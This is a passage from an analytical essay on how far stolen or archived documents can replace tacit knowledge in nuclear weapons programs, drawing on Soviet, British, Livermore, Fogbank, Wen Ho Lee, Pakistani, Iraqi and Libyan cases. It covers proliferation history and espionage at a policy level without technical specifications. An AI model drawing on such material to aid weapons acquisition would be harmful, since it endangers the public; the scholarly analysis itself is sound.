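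The Soviet designers had solved their main problems about seven months before their plutonium parts were ready. In Britain the design and the material were finished within a few months of each other, so a faster design would have brought the test forward very little without earlier plutonium. The plutonium shortage also slowed the design work, because the metallurgists could do little with the metal until 1951. As in the Soviet case, the length of the program therefore sets only an upper limit on how hard the weapon was to make.

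For the same reason, Britain's slower progress does not show that the veterans were of little use. Britain could not commit people and money on Stalin's scale. Fakley, a Ministry of Defence official, wrote that the British program would have been very different without the wartime collaboration. He had an interest in praising the partnership, which had resumed in 1958, and Penney edited the text. But the claim is plausible, since a small program that pursued one design and succeeded at its first test must have avoided many wrong turns.

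Success in one test did not mean that Britain could manufacture bombs routinely. The weapon that followed was Blue Danube. *First Waltz*, a history of the weapon, reports that the first examples were hand-crafted prototypes, which the air force received before engineers had fully tested them.

### A laboratory that could read the files

The first Soviet test led Edward Teller and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence to campaign for a second American weapons laboratory. It opened in September 1952 at a former naval air station in Livermore, California. The laboratory, now called Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 75 staff on its first day and about 1,000 a year later, according to its own history.

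Few of Livermore's original staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Most came from a group of about 40 people at Berkeley who had studied thermonuclear explosions experimentally. Half of that group were young physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Teller had spent the war at Los Alamos, but he had concentrated on the idea of a hydrogen bomb and had little to do with the practical problems of building an atomic one.

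Livermore staff with the right security clearance could consult the diagrams and data Los Alamos had produced, and Los Alamos gave the new laboratory some technical help. Working together in person was harder, because people at Los Alamos resented Teller's criticism of them and felt they had not received due credit for the first thermonuclear explosion. Livermore therefore had excellent documents but limited contact with the people who had written them, which was almost the reverse of the situation of Collins's successful laser builders.

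### Three failures and a success

Livermore fired its first device, called Ruth, on March 31, 1953, less than seven months after opening. The core was made of uranium hydride instead of metal, which the designers hoped would lead to smaller bombs and teach them about thermonuclear reactions. Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020), a blog post by the Livermore physicist Tom Ramos, gives the intended yield as one or two kilotons of TNT. When a safety official asked how large the explosion could possibly be, an engineer answered 30 kilotons.

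Ramos puts the actual yield at about 80 tons. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025), a local watchdog group's list of tests, puts it at about 200 tons. Either figure makes it a fizzle, an explosion far weaker than intended. More than half of the steel tower that held the device was still standing. Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos recorded it first. A second hydride device fizzled on April 11.

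Livermore's next failure was its first thermonuclear device, tested in the Pacific in April 1954. The laboratory's history gives the yield as 100 kilotons, when 1,000 were expected. Tri-Valley CAREs gives 110 kilotons, while MacKenzie and Spinardi say it was less than a tenth of what the designers expected. A thermonuclear device needs a fission bomb to set it off, and Livermore had none that worked. It borrowed one from Los Alamos, as Physics and History's *Koon* (2020) explains, so its main contribution was the thermonuclear part. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the government's scientific advisory committee on atomic energy, called Livermore's effort "amateurish".

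Los Alamos tested five thermonuclear devices in the same series, and all of them exploded with at least the expected force. But its experienced designers had badly underestimated the first explosion, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died. Their experience had enabled them to design a type of device that worked, but they still could not reliably predict its yield.

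Two young physicists, Harold Brown and John Foster, then took over Livermore's weapons program and announced that it would move away from the direction Teller had set. On March 1, 1955, as part of the Teapot test series, the laboratory tested a compact fission device that yielded about 7 kilotons. Atomic Archive's *Operation Teapot* describes the series as Livermore's first success after two and a half years of trying. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, others did not begin to trust Livermore as a design laboratory until 1956.

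### Whether novelty explains the failures

Dennis argues that Livermore's designers had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos and still could not make a working weapon in their first two tests, which he takes as a striking example of the importance of tacit knowledge. But they were not trying to make a weapon that Los Alamos had already made. Livermore's founders wanted a laboratory for new ideas, and they deliberately chose a different kind of core. Dennis concedes that this was part of their problem, as do MacKenzie and Spinardi.

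The objection is strong. Los Alamos's files described metal cores and could not have contained a finished recipe for a hydride bomb that nobody had built. Replying to a reader of his blog, Ramos said that a major difficulty was that hydrides lacked equations of state, which describe how a material responds to pressure and heat. Richard Feynman had run into the same problem when he tried to assess a hydride bomb during the war. Los Alamos did not have this knowledge in any form, so neither its documents nor its staff could have supplied it. The 1954 thermonuclear test also departed from a proven approach, because Teller went back to an older idea of his after Los Alamos had shown that a newer one worked.

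Livermore's failures therefore do not show that a competent team with full documents would fail to copy a bomb. Its staff might well have succeeded at once if they had simply reproduced a Los Alamos weapon with the same suppliers and metal.

But novelty is also only a partial explanation. The device that worked in 1955 was new too, although according to the laboratory's history, its main line of small weapons combined elements of earlier designs. By then the designers had three failures to learn from and had given up Teller's approach, and it is hard to tell which helped more. Choosing what to try is also part of a designer's skill. A more experienced designer might have seen that a material with so little data was a poor choice for a first test. On this reading, access to the files did not give Livermore the judgment it needed to go beyond them. That would matter much more to a thief who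 wanted to improve on a stolen design than to one who was content to copy it.

### Design without the wait for material

Livermore separates the time needed for design from the time needed for fissile material better than any other case. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it was the only program after the Manhattan Project that did not have to produce its own fissile material, because it could draw on the American stock. If we apply the formula for the Soviet case to Livermore, *M* is close to zero, and the time to a bomb depends almost entirely on *D*, the design time.

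The supply of material also helps explain why Britain's first test succeeded and Livermore's failed, even though Livermore had better documents. A successful first test may reflect a team's caution as much as its skill. Britain had barely enough plutonium for one core and spent years on trials before risking it. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, wanted his laboratory to gain testing experience quickly, and the main consequence of a failure was embarrassment.

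Even Livermore's two and a half years to a success partly reflect the test schedule, not just design work. The government tested in Nevada in odd-numbered years and in the Pacific, where it tested large thermonuclear devices, in even-numbered ones. After the failures of April 1953, the next regular opportunity to test a small fission device in Nevada was the 1955 series, in which Livermore succeeded. Its designers may have had a workable bomb some time before they could prove that it worked.

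## American designers' judgment, copied computer codes and the material Fogbank

American weapons designers who worked with decades of records told interviewers that they could not rely on them alone, and the government later had great trouble remaking the material Fogbank from its own files. If documents can replace experienced people anywhere in this field, they should have done so at the two American weapons laboratories, which by the late 1980s also had the results of many nuclear tests and the fastest computers available. The collection has kept growing, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes the laboratory's classified library as the most comprehensive in the world, with material going back to the Manhattan Project.

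### What the codes leave to the designer

Weapons scientists call the computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion "codes". MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed designers at the laboratories, found that a modern American code typically ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. Although most of the physics in the codes was beyond dispute, a designer could not simply enter a design and read off the result.

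The physical processes in a bomb interact in ways that no computer can calculate exactly, so every computer code relies on approximations. One American designer said that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations. Another estimated that the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

American designers had the most trouble with the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon, and especially with boosting, in which a small amount of fusion fuel strengthens the primary's chain reaction. They could learn little about boosting from laboratory experiments because the fusion begins only once the fission explosion is under way. They were more confident about the secondary, which the primary sets off, because matter behaves more simply at very high temperatures and pressures.

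Nuclear tests filled some of these gaps. Designers adjusted each code to fit the measurements, and would not use a new one until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 percent of it. Some devices fell well short of the predicted yield for reasons nobody could explain, and sometimes the designers did not know why a code had given the right yield.

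An unexplained success is a problem for anyone who relies on a code, because a model that fits one design may be badly wrong for the next. A test mostly measures totals, such as the energy released, and several different models may fit the same total. Designers could not put instruments inside the bomb to find out which model was right, because the bomb would then not work. The laboratories used 10 to 30 percent of American tests to check the physics instead of a particular weapon, but those tests had the same limitation.

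Designers therefore relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how a weapon would respond to age, temperature or small variations in production. New designers acquired it by working with senior ones, who reviewed their simulations and their interpretations of test results. The interviewees thought a physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and no more than eighty at the peak around 1976. Another counted about seventy in the late 1980s.

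One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. "It's too dynamic," he said. He may have meant that nobody could express the knowledge in words, or that it changed faster than he could write it down. If it changed that fast, a thief with the laboratory's latest working notes would have obtained more of it than a reader of any textbook.

Production needed judgment too. Parts sometimes arrived with small scratches, and discarding or fully testing each one would have cost too much. The factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon. They had to judge each case because a drawing of the ideal part could not list every acceptable departure from it.

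### Whether the designers had a reason to say this

Many of the designers opposed a comprehensive ban on nuclear testing. If codes and documents were sufficient, the laboratories would have had a weaker case for further tests and less need for experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raised the suspicion that these interests had influenced the designers' testimony, and accepted that some of it was part of a campaign against the ban.

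They replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not argue that the codes were enough either, although they might have gained from saying so, and some gave good reasons for doubting it. This makes it less likely that the designers were merely defending their jobs, but some suspicion remains, since the computer specialists worked for the same laboratories and presumably shared many of the designers' assumptions.

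The laboratories' own history provides somewhat firmer evidence. In 1958 the United States voluntarily paused testing for three years. Older interviewees recalled that their colleagues came to trust the codes more during the pause, particularly the younger ones after some senior staff had left. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how weapons are affected as they age by the decay of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used in boosting. The result cast doubt on many weapons already in the arsenal. This is good evidence that people can trust a code too much, but weaker evidence for the value of judgment, because experienced designers might have made the same mistake.

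A more important limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, boosted weapons. The military wanted small warheads, so designers had pushed their primaries close to the point where a slight error would cause failure. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that bigger, simpler weapons tolerate more error and that the need for judgment in designing them is more open to dispute. A state that wants a crude first bomb may therefore need much less judgment than one trying to reproduce a modern American warhead.

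MacKenzie made the same point in a 1997 article for the London Review of Books, where he also described the Department of Energy's large Knowledge Preservation Project, which the department had set up to record what the designers knew before they retired or died. He expected only partial success, even for people working from surviving blueprints, because some components, above all the explosives, are very sensitive to production details that change over time and are hard to document.

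### The codes that Wen Ho Lee copied

In December 1999 federal prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, who had worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, with copying classified codes and data to an unsecured computer network and portable tapes. They did not charge him with spying. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts, and the government dropped the rest. Lee said he had destroyed the tapes, and there is no public evidence that another state obtained the files. We can't learn from the case what a foreign weapons program would have done with the files, but it led several experts to give their opinions in court.

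Stephen Younger, who was in charge of nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the files, combined with someone who knew how to use them, could change the global strategic balance if they fell into the wrong hands. Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, stated for the defense that the codes would have little or no effect on the nuclear balance even if China obtained them. John Richter, a veteran Los Alamos weapons designer, testified that about 99 percent of the information was already public.

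These opinions conflict less than they seem to. Younger described what a skilled user could design, whereas Agnew considered the military effect on a country that already had thermonuclear weapons. Richter's percentage does not settle how valuable the files were, because their value may have depended mostly on the small part that was secret.

Designers had adjusted the codes to fit American tests. The interviews with them suggest that a stolen copy would therefore give a state that had never carried out its own tests some of the benefit of the American ones, saving it considerable effort. But the adjustments are reliable mainly for weapons similar to the ones tested. The code would still produce a number for a design outside that range, and an inexperienced user might not know that the design had gone beyond it.

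China had its own designers and test results and could have checked the American codes against them, so it was well placed to use the files but needed them less. A state without tests had more to learn from the files but fewer ways to notice a wrong answer. It could reduce that risk by keeping to a proven American design, if it had also obtained the data describing one. Either state would still have to choose a design and judge the result, because the code would do only the calculation. Someone running copied model weights has less of this work to do.

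### Why the new Fogbank failed

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads, including the W76, a thermonuclear warhead carried by submarine-launched Trident missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, started a program in 2000 to extend the life of the W76 and needed to make more Fogbank.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later examined what went wrong. According to its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The factory, at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, had closed, and workers had dismantled all of it except a pilot plant that could make small quantities.

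NNSA recognized these risks at the start. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005, which would leave about two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, staff would practice in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other programs. It also dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead program, NNSA had warned against assuming it could repeat a past success.

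In March 2007 staff discovered problems with the final batches. NNSA declared a "Code Blue" emergency but could not solve the problems in time to finish the first refurbished warhead that September, and completed it a year later. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million paid for renewed work on a substitute, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

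Los Alamos explained the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and that the new factory produced purer Fogbank than the old one had. The purer material did not work as intended because it contained too little of an impurity that the original process had happened to leave behind. The people who ran that process had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had not recorded its role. Once the new team understood this, it changed the process to make Fogbank as impure as before.

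### Lost knowledge or bad management

In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or the knowledge of how to produce it, although it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. This contradicts what GAO had written five months earlier. NNSA had an obvious interest in the denial, but it may be right in a narrow sense. It had enough records to reconstruct the written process, although that process had never been sufficient to produce the material.

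GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the factory's late opening corresponded almost exactly to the program's delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited GAO's findings to rebut a journalist who had presented the delay as a sign of eroding technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico complained in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had used Fogbank to argue for new warheads, when restoring production had only required more emphasis on it. Both organizations favor reducing nuclear arsenals, and claims of lost expertise helped the case for building new weapons.

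But bad management and missing knowledge could both have contributed. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning the process, and it took about that long. The factory opened around the spring of 2006, and NNSA said it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Better management would have started the relearning sooner and probably avoided the delay to the warhead, but the staff would still have had to relearn the process.

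### A fact that nobody knew

The retired workers probably had tacit knowledge of the Fogbank process that the new team may have lacked. But nobody had known that the impurity was important, so its role was not part of that tacit knowledge. The old factory had supplied the impurity by accident.

If a worker has a skill that the documents omit, a newcomer can hire the worker or arrange a visit, as the successful laser builders did. But the Fogbank workers could have answered every question honestly without mentioning the impurity. They might have helped indirectly by insisting on their old equipment and methods, since an exact copy of the old factory would have produced good Fogbank even if nobody understood why. NNSA could not simply build such a copy, because the new factory had to meet modern health and safety requirements.

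NNSA had to investigate to find the fact, which was easier for the Americans than it would be for a thief because they knew how the original material performed and still had warheads that contained it. Someone who had stolen only the 1980s production records might have made the same overly pure material with nothing to compare it to.

But once investigators have found such a fact, they can write it down in a sentence. Fuchs passed one to Moscow, the finding about reactor plutonium. The American files on Fogbank should now be much more useful to a thief than the originals were, because the failure forced the staff to learn why the process worked. A designer's judgment is harder to transfer in writing, because it consists of many small assessments rather than one missing fact.

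### Skill spread over many specialties

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, criticized MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention. He argued that skill in nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that when the work changes, the skill changes with it rather than vanishing. On this view, a count of fifty good designers is a poor measure of a country's knowledge, because it leaves out the metallurgists, explosives engineers, machinists and programmers.

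The Fogbank case supports this criticism in some respects. The missing knowledge concerned a manufacturing process, not the design of a bomb, and NNSA drew on several of its sites and on commercial companies to recover it. The work on a substitute also shows one skill growing while another declined. In 2000 Los Alamos's simulations could not show conclusively that the substitute would behave like Fogbank. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough for NNSA to start developing the substitute for use in the W76, although the United States had held no nuclear tests in between.

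But new skills do not always make up for the old ones, and the staff may not notice the difference. During the testing pause that began in 1958, they became more confident in their codes but judged aging weapons less accurately. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 current and retired leaders to discuss its future. Some feared their successors would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on very little data. They too had an interest in continued testing, but the earlier pause gave them some reason for concern.

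Ritchie (2023) leaves room for both views in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. People may therefore retain a skill but be unable to use it because the factory has gone.

The production of pits, the plutonium cores of primaries, shows how hard it is to separate the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015) reports that the United States made up to 2,000 pits a year until 1989 and had since made only 29 for the stockpile. Congress had told NNSA to reach a rate of 80 a year for 90 days in 2027. The report concentrated on two physical requirements, floor space and the amount of radioactive material the building could safely hold, and found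 that nobody had rigorously calculated how much of either NNSA would need for the higher rate.

The 29 pits are evidence that Los Alamos had kept or recovered the necessary skills, as Sims would expect, but not that its staff could run a factory at anything like the old rate. GAO had a similar concern about explosives. The War Zone quotes Allison Bawden, a GAO director, who told Congress in March 2020 that future warheads would need some explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993. She cited Fogbank as an example of what can happen when production restarts after a long break.

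## Pakistan, Iraq and Libya: designs and equipment from abroad

Pakistan, Iraq and Libya lacked laboratories like America's and tried to compensate with foreign designs and equipment. Only Pakistan built a bomb. All three drew on related uranium enrichment technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole it from Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Libya later bought versions of it from a network led by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Differences in the drawings are therefore unlikely to explain why only Pakistan succeeded.

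### Khan's years in the Netherlands

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the slightly lighter form that a bomb needs from the rest. Urenco's machines drew heavily on the work of Gernot Zippe, an engineer whom the Soviet Union detained after the Second World War and put to work on centrifuges. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that Zippe continued this work for a German firm after leaving the Soviet Union, and then spent two years with American researchers. Zippe had therefore already carried the technology out of the Soviet Union before Khan took it to Pakistan.

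Khan had studied metallurgy in the Netherlands and Belgium. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he joined a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner in May 1972 and visited the partner's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed place with a snack shop in the centrifuge building, where the staff did not mind Khan walking through with a notebook. In 1974 he gained access to classified design documents. A veteran of the program recalled that Khan saw a lot of data on one German centrifuge because the Dutch were in a hurry to set it up.

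Khan reportedly took detailed notes and made lists of equipment. MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986) says he sent them to Pakistan, where officials quietly began buying components. He went home in 1975 and eventually took charge of building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

What Khan took is still uncertain. A Dutch investigation concluded that Pakistan had obtained the design of a Dutch centrifuge and copied it, and Western intelligence agencies later found that Pakistan had also built two German types. But Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, notes that the government's public report said little about this. The Dutch foreign minister later wrote only of a "serious suspicion" that Khan had stolen the blueprints.

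Pakistan gained Khan as well as the documents. He had spent about three years among people who were developing the centrifuges, and could presumably answer many questions about the drawings. His case therefore does not show what a state could do with centrifuge drawings alone.

In a television interview summarized in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009), Khan said that Pakistan first enriched uranium by centrifuge in April 1978, about three years after his return, and reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983. So Pakistan needed seven or eight years to produce uranium suitable for weapons, even with drawings, shopping lists and Khan, who had seen the originals.

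One difficulty was getting the equipment, much of which Pakistan could not manufacture. A single unit from a Swiss firm filled three military transport planes. Telegrams published by the National Security Archive (2011) show that the United States and Britain ran a secret diplomatic campaign in the late 1970s to stop such purchases. Khan's lists were valuable because a buyer who knows what a plant requires can place orders before foreign governments understand what the orders are for.

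### How much Pakistan owed to Khan

*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) argues that Pakistan could not have built its centrifuges or its weapons without extensive foreign help. Mansoor Ahmed's 2022 book *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* gives more of the credit to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which A.Q. Khan's rival Munir Ahmed Khan chaired from 1972 to 1991.

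According to Ahmed, the commission had identified centrifuges as the most promising method before A. Q. Khan wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in September 1974 to offer his help. One of its officials, Shafiq Butt, organized the secret buying network. In 1975 Munir Khan ordered his staff to stockpile everything the project needed within two years, because supplier countries were tightening their rules after India's 1974 nuclear test. Ahmed accepts that A. Q. Khan's information gave the Pakistanis confidence and helped them list what to buy. But he stresses that the commission tended to solve technical problems by improvising locally, which he says A. Q. Khan looked down on.

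Fair (2023) points out in a review of the book that Munir Khan was Ahmed's uncle and that Ahmed reached his other interviewees through this connection. Ahmed disclosed the relationship, but his witnesses may have expected him to favor their side. A. Q. Khan was not neutral either. In Arab News' *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, he attributed the program's success to his staff, who worked 16 to 18 hours a day, and to the decision to plan the main plant while setting up a pilot plant.

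The two accounts conflict less than the rivalry between the two men would suggest. Ahmed does not deny that the stolen information was useful or that much of the equipment came from abroad. Foreign suppliers, however, could not run the plant for Pakistan. The accounts disagree about how much of this help Pakistan could have done without. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help, so Albright and Hinderstein's claim may be too strong.

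### The Chinese bomb design

Centrifuges gave Pakistan a way to make fissile material, but it also needed a weapon. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) traces China's help to a 1976 meeting between Mao Zedong and Bhutto. Smith and Warrick's *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes* draws on Khan's own written accounts, which describe a military plane leaving western China in 1982 with enough enriched uranium for two bombs and a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested.

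Pakistan's foreign ministry called the report "baseless", according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009), and China has long denied helping any country acquire the bomb. But good evidence supports at least part of the story. When Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the bomb documents that Pakistan had supplied. The National Security Archive (2004) considers this the first evidence to link China conclusively with Pakistan's weapons program. The Archive also published a June 1983 paper in which the State Department said that China had possibly helped Pakistan design a nuclear device.

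Khan maintained that the Chinese package had significantly sped up the work, but Dennis judged that it had made very little difference, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb. American officials said that Pakistan took several years to master implosion even though it was working from a proven design. One of them reportedly said that even a "cookbook design" might not work at the first attempt.

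The Soviet and British bombs had to wait for plutonium, so their dates are poor evidence of how long it takes to copy a design. Pakistan's case is more informative because the country seems to have had a proven design and enough uranium for two bombs at the same time. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), a blog post, quotes a passage about the uranium from *Eating Grass*, a history by the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan. The passage dates the delivery to 1981 and says that the Chinese uranium stayed in storage until 1985. By then Pakistan could enrich its own uranium and offered to return the loan, but China told it to keep the uranium as a gift.

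A. Q. Khan said that he wrote to Pakistan's president, General Zia, on December 10, 1984, to report that a weapon was ready and could be detonated at a week's notice. If the weapon was ready by then, Pakistan took between two and four years to build it from the blueprint, and had enough material for a first bomb during that time. Khariton's team took a little over three years to solve its design problems after receiving Fuchs's documents, though it spent part of that time setting up a laboratory.

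The Pakistani figure should be used cautiously, for several reasons. Pakistan may not have wanted to use borrowed uranium, which would have given it less reason to hurry with the weapon until its own supply was ready. It also wasn't starting from nothing when the blueprint arrived. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in the early summer of 1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan was "probably capable of producing a workable device", and expected a shortage of fissile material to delay a test until 1983. If they were right, Pakistan had little need of a Chinese design.

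The analysts probably overestimated Pakistan's progress, since the claim that a weapon was ready in 1984 rests largely on Khan's word. The State Department wrote in a June 1983 paper that Pakistan still had far to go before it possessed nuclear weapons. Khan dated his successful "cold tests", trials of a bomb without the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear explosion, to 1983 and early 1984. These tests could not show how powerful the real weapon would be, and Pakistan carried out no full nuclear tests until May 1998.

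We also do not know how long the Pakistanis would have taken without the blueprint, which is what Khan and Dennis disagree about. A proven design would have spared them some choices and false starts, as Fuchs's documents did for the Soviet team, but they would still have had to run most of the trials. So the blueprint could have sped up the work, as Khan said, even though the learning that Dennis describes took years.

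### What Iraq bought

Iraq relied more on purchases than Pakistan did, and its program is easier to study because international inspectors examined it in great detail after the 1991 Gulf War. The program seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had high priority, generous funding, a fairly large technical workforce and ample computing power. If purchases could make up for missing experience, Iraq was well placed to benefit, so MacKenzie and Spinardi used it to test the idea that black-boxing had made specialized skill unnecessary.

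The Iraqis searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons design. They bought furnaces, presses and measuring instruments from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy, France, Sweden and Japan. Foreign governments intercepted some orders, particularly for precision electrical equipment, but many others got through.

Iraq also received centrifuge help from people who knew the technology. At least two experts from the German firm MAN Technologie, a partner of Urenco, supplied blueprints and design know-how for an early machine and a nearly complete set of blueprints for a much more advanced one. In a talk reported by the Wilson Center, David Albright, who had worked with the inspectors in Iraq, named another German company, H+H Metalform, as a key supplier. Iraqi scientists also drew on a freely available report that Zippe had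 published in 1960, according to Carrigan (2007) in *Learning to build the bomb*.

By 1991 Iraq's weapon designers had produced at least five designs but had not settled on one. The American weapons designer David Dorn considered the designs "all primitive", though each improved on the last. The Iraqis had not yet tested a complete implosion system. They also seem to have doubted that they could achieve a powerful and even implosion in a bomb small enough for a missile. To compensate, they were considering a core so close to a chain reaction that a fire or a minor knock might have set it off.

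Choosing the core required the kind of judgment that American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi they had learned from senior colleagues. A team can learn from a textbook why such a core is dangerous, but it is harder to learn from one how far to trust its own explosives. The Iraqis had nobody who had made this decision before.

Fissile material was an even greater obstacle. The Iraqis did not plan to have a group of 500 centrifuges running until 1996. They also built calutrons, the electromagnetic machines the United States had used to enrich uranium during the Second World War. Dennis points out that after a year of operation the American plants had produced only enough uranium for one bomb, the one dropped on Hiroshima. Intelligence agencies had assumed that Iraq would start where other states had left off instead of repeating the Manhattan Project. Dennis thinks the agencies misjudged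 how skilled the Iraqis were.

### Why Iraq had no bomb by 1991

The inspectors' findings suggested that personnel were Iraq's weak point, and one assessment called a "lack of skilled personnel" its "nuclear Achilles heel". The shortage affected both enrichment and weapon design. A shortage of staff is not quite the same as a lack of tacit knowledge, because a country with too few engineers of any kind would struggle even with excellent instructions. But the Iraqis also had to develop much of the technology themselves through extensive experiments, even though they had already collected a great deal of explicit knowledge and related equipment. This points more specifically to a lack of tacit knowledge.

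An Israeli air raid in 1981 also set the program back by wrecking Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that may have been the intended source of plutonium. The Iraqis then had to concentrate on enriching uranium, which specialists generally consider much harder. This helps explain why they had so little fissile material ten years later. The raid is a weaker explanation for the unsettled weapon design, because the designers could still do calculations and test explosives without a reactor.

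Export controls probably slowed the work too, since the Iraqis had to find another way to replace each intercepted order. But Iraq's many successful purchases suggest that the controls were weak. Albright said that only the war, not export controls or international inspections, had stopped the centrifuge effort.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans blames management in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He argues that a nuclear weapons program depends on scientists and engineers who are committed to their profession and free to exercise it. Where state institutions are weak, a ruler can treat the program as a personal instrument, interfering in technical decisions and rewarding loyalty or impressive promises. Scientists respond by hiding problems and protecting themselves, and the work slows or fails however much money the ruler spends. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one of Hymans's main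 examples.

If Hymans is right, sending Iraq more experienced people would not have helped much, because the same managers would have wasted their skills too. His explanation is compatible with tacit knowledge being important, though. People acquire a skill by trying things, failing and telling one another what went wrong, and they are less likely to do this if they fear the consequences. A badly run program may therefore fail to develop the tacit knowledge that it cannot buy.

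Political pressure does not always have this effect. Beria supervised the Soviet physicists, who believed that their lives depended on the result, and they succeeded. Pakistan's program also succeeded, although it was full of infighting and two of President Zia's advisers tried to have Munir Khan removed by discrediting his work on plutonium. Hymans could answer that Kurchatov and Khariton kept more control over the technical work than Iraqi scientists had. But that answer depends on details of how each program was run, and it is hard to measure political interference without knowing how the program turned out.

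All of these causes probably contributed, but the evidence does not show how much each did. The war ended the program before anyone could see whether it would have worked, and specialists disagree about how close Iraq was by then. Its fifteen or so years of effort therefore show how slow the work was, but not that it would have failed.

### Libya's unopened boxes

Libya bought the most complete package and made the least progress with it. It became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s and hired a European expert, but told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had not produced a working centrifuge. An early attempt to deal with Khan also achieved little. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, the Libyans decided against buying complete centrifuges because they thought Khan's information was not worth what they had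 paid.

Libya returned to Khan in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type and most of the parts for another 200. In September 2000 it obtained two centrifuges of a more advanced type and ordered 10,000 of that type. Parts for these began to arrive in December 2002. Libya also bought a large machine shop to make centrifuges itself, and Khan's network supplied documents on how to design and make a bomb.

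In December 2003, after an investigation by American and British intelligence, Libya agreed to give up the program. Inspectors who visited the following month found the advanced centrifuge parts and the machine shop all boxed and unopened. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reported that Libya said it had never assessed the bomb documents. According to a Reuters summary of the report, carried in Dawn, the agency had found no evidence that Libya had begun to build a warhead, although a university in Tripoli had a laboratory that would have been of some use for weapons research. By March 2004 the United States had removed the centrifuges and related equipment.

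Four years later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concluded that Libya's capabilities at the time were "not suited for the design or manufacturing of nuclear weapons components", as quoted in Arab News.

The unopened boxes are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than Libya's failure in the 1980s, when it had expert help and was actually trying to make a centrifuge. Libya had not tried to assemble what was in the boxes, and most of the advanced parts had arrived within about a year of the inspection. It may also have been losing interest, or keeping the equipment to bargain with. Libya's claim never to have assessed the bomb documents, if true, is also better evidence than the boxes. It suggests that Libya lacked people who could understand the documents, since officials who had paid for them would probably have asked such people for an opinion.

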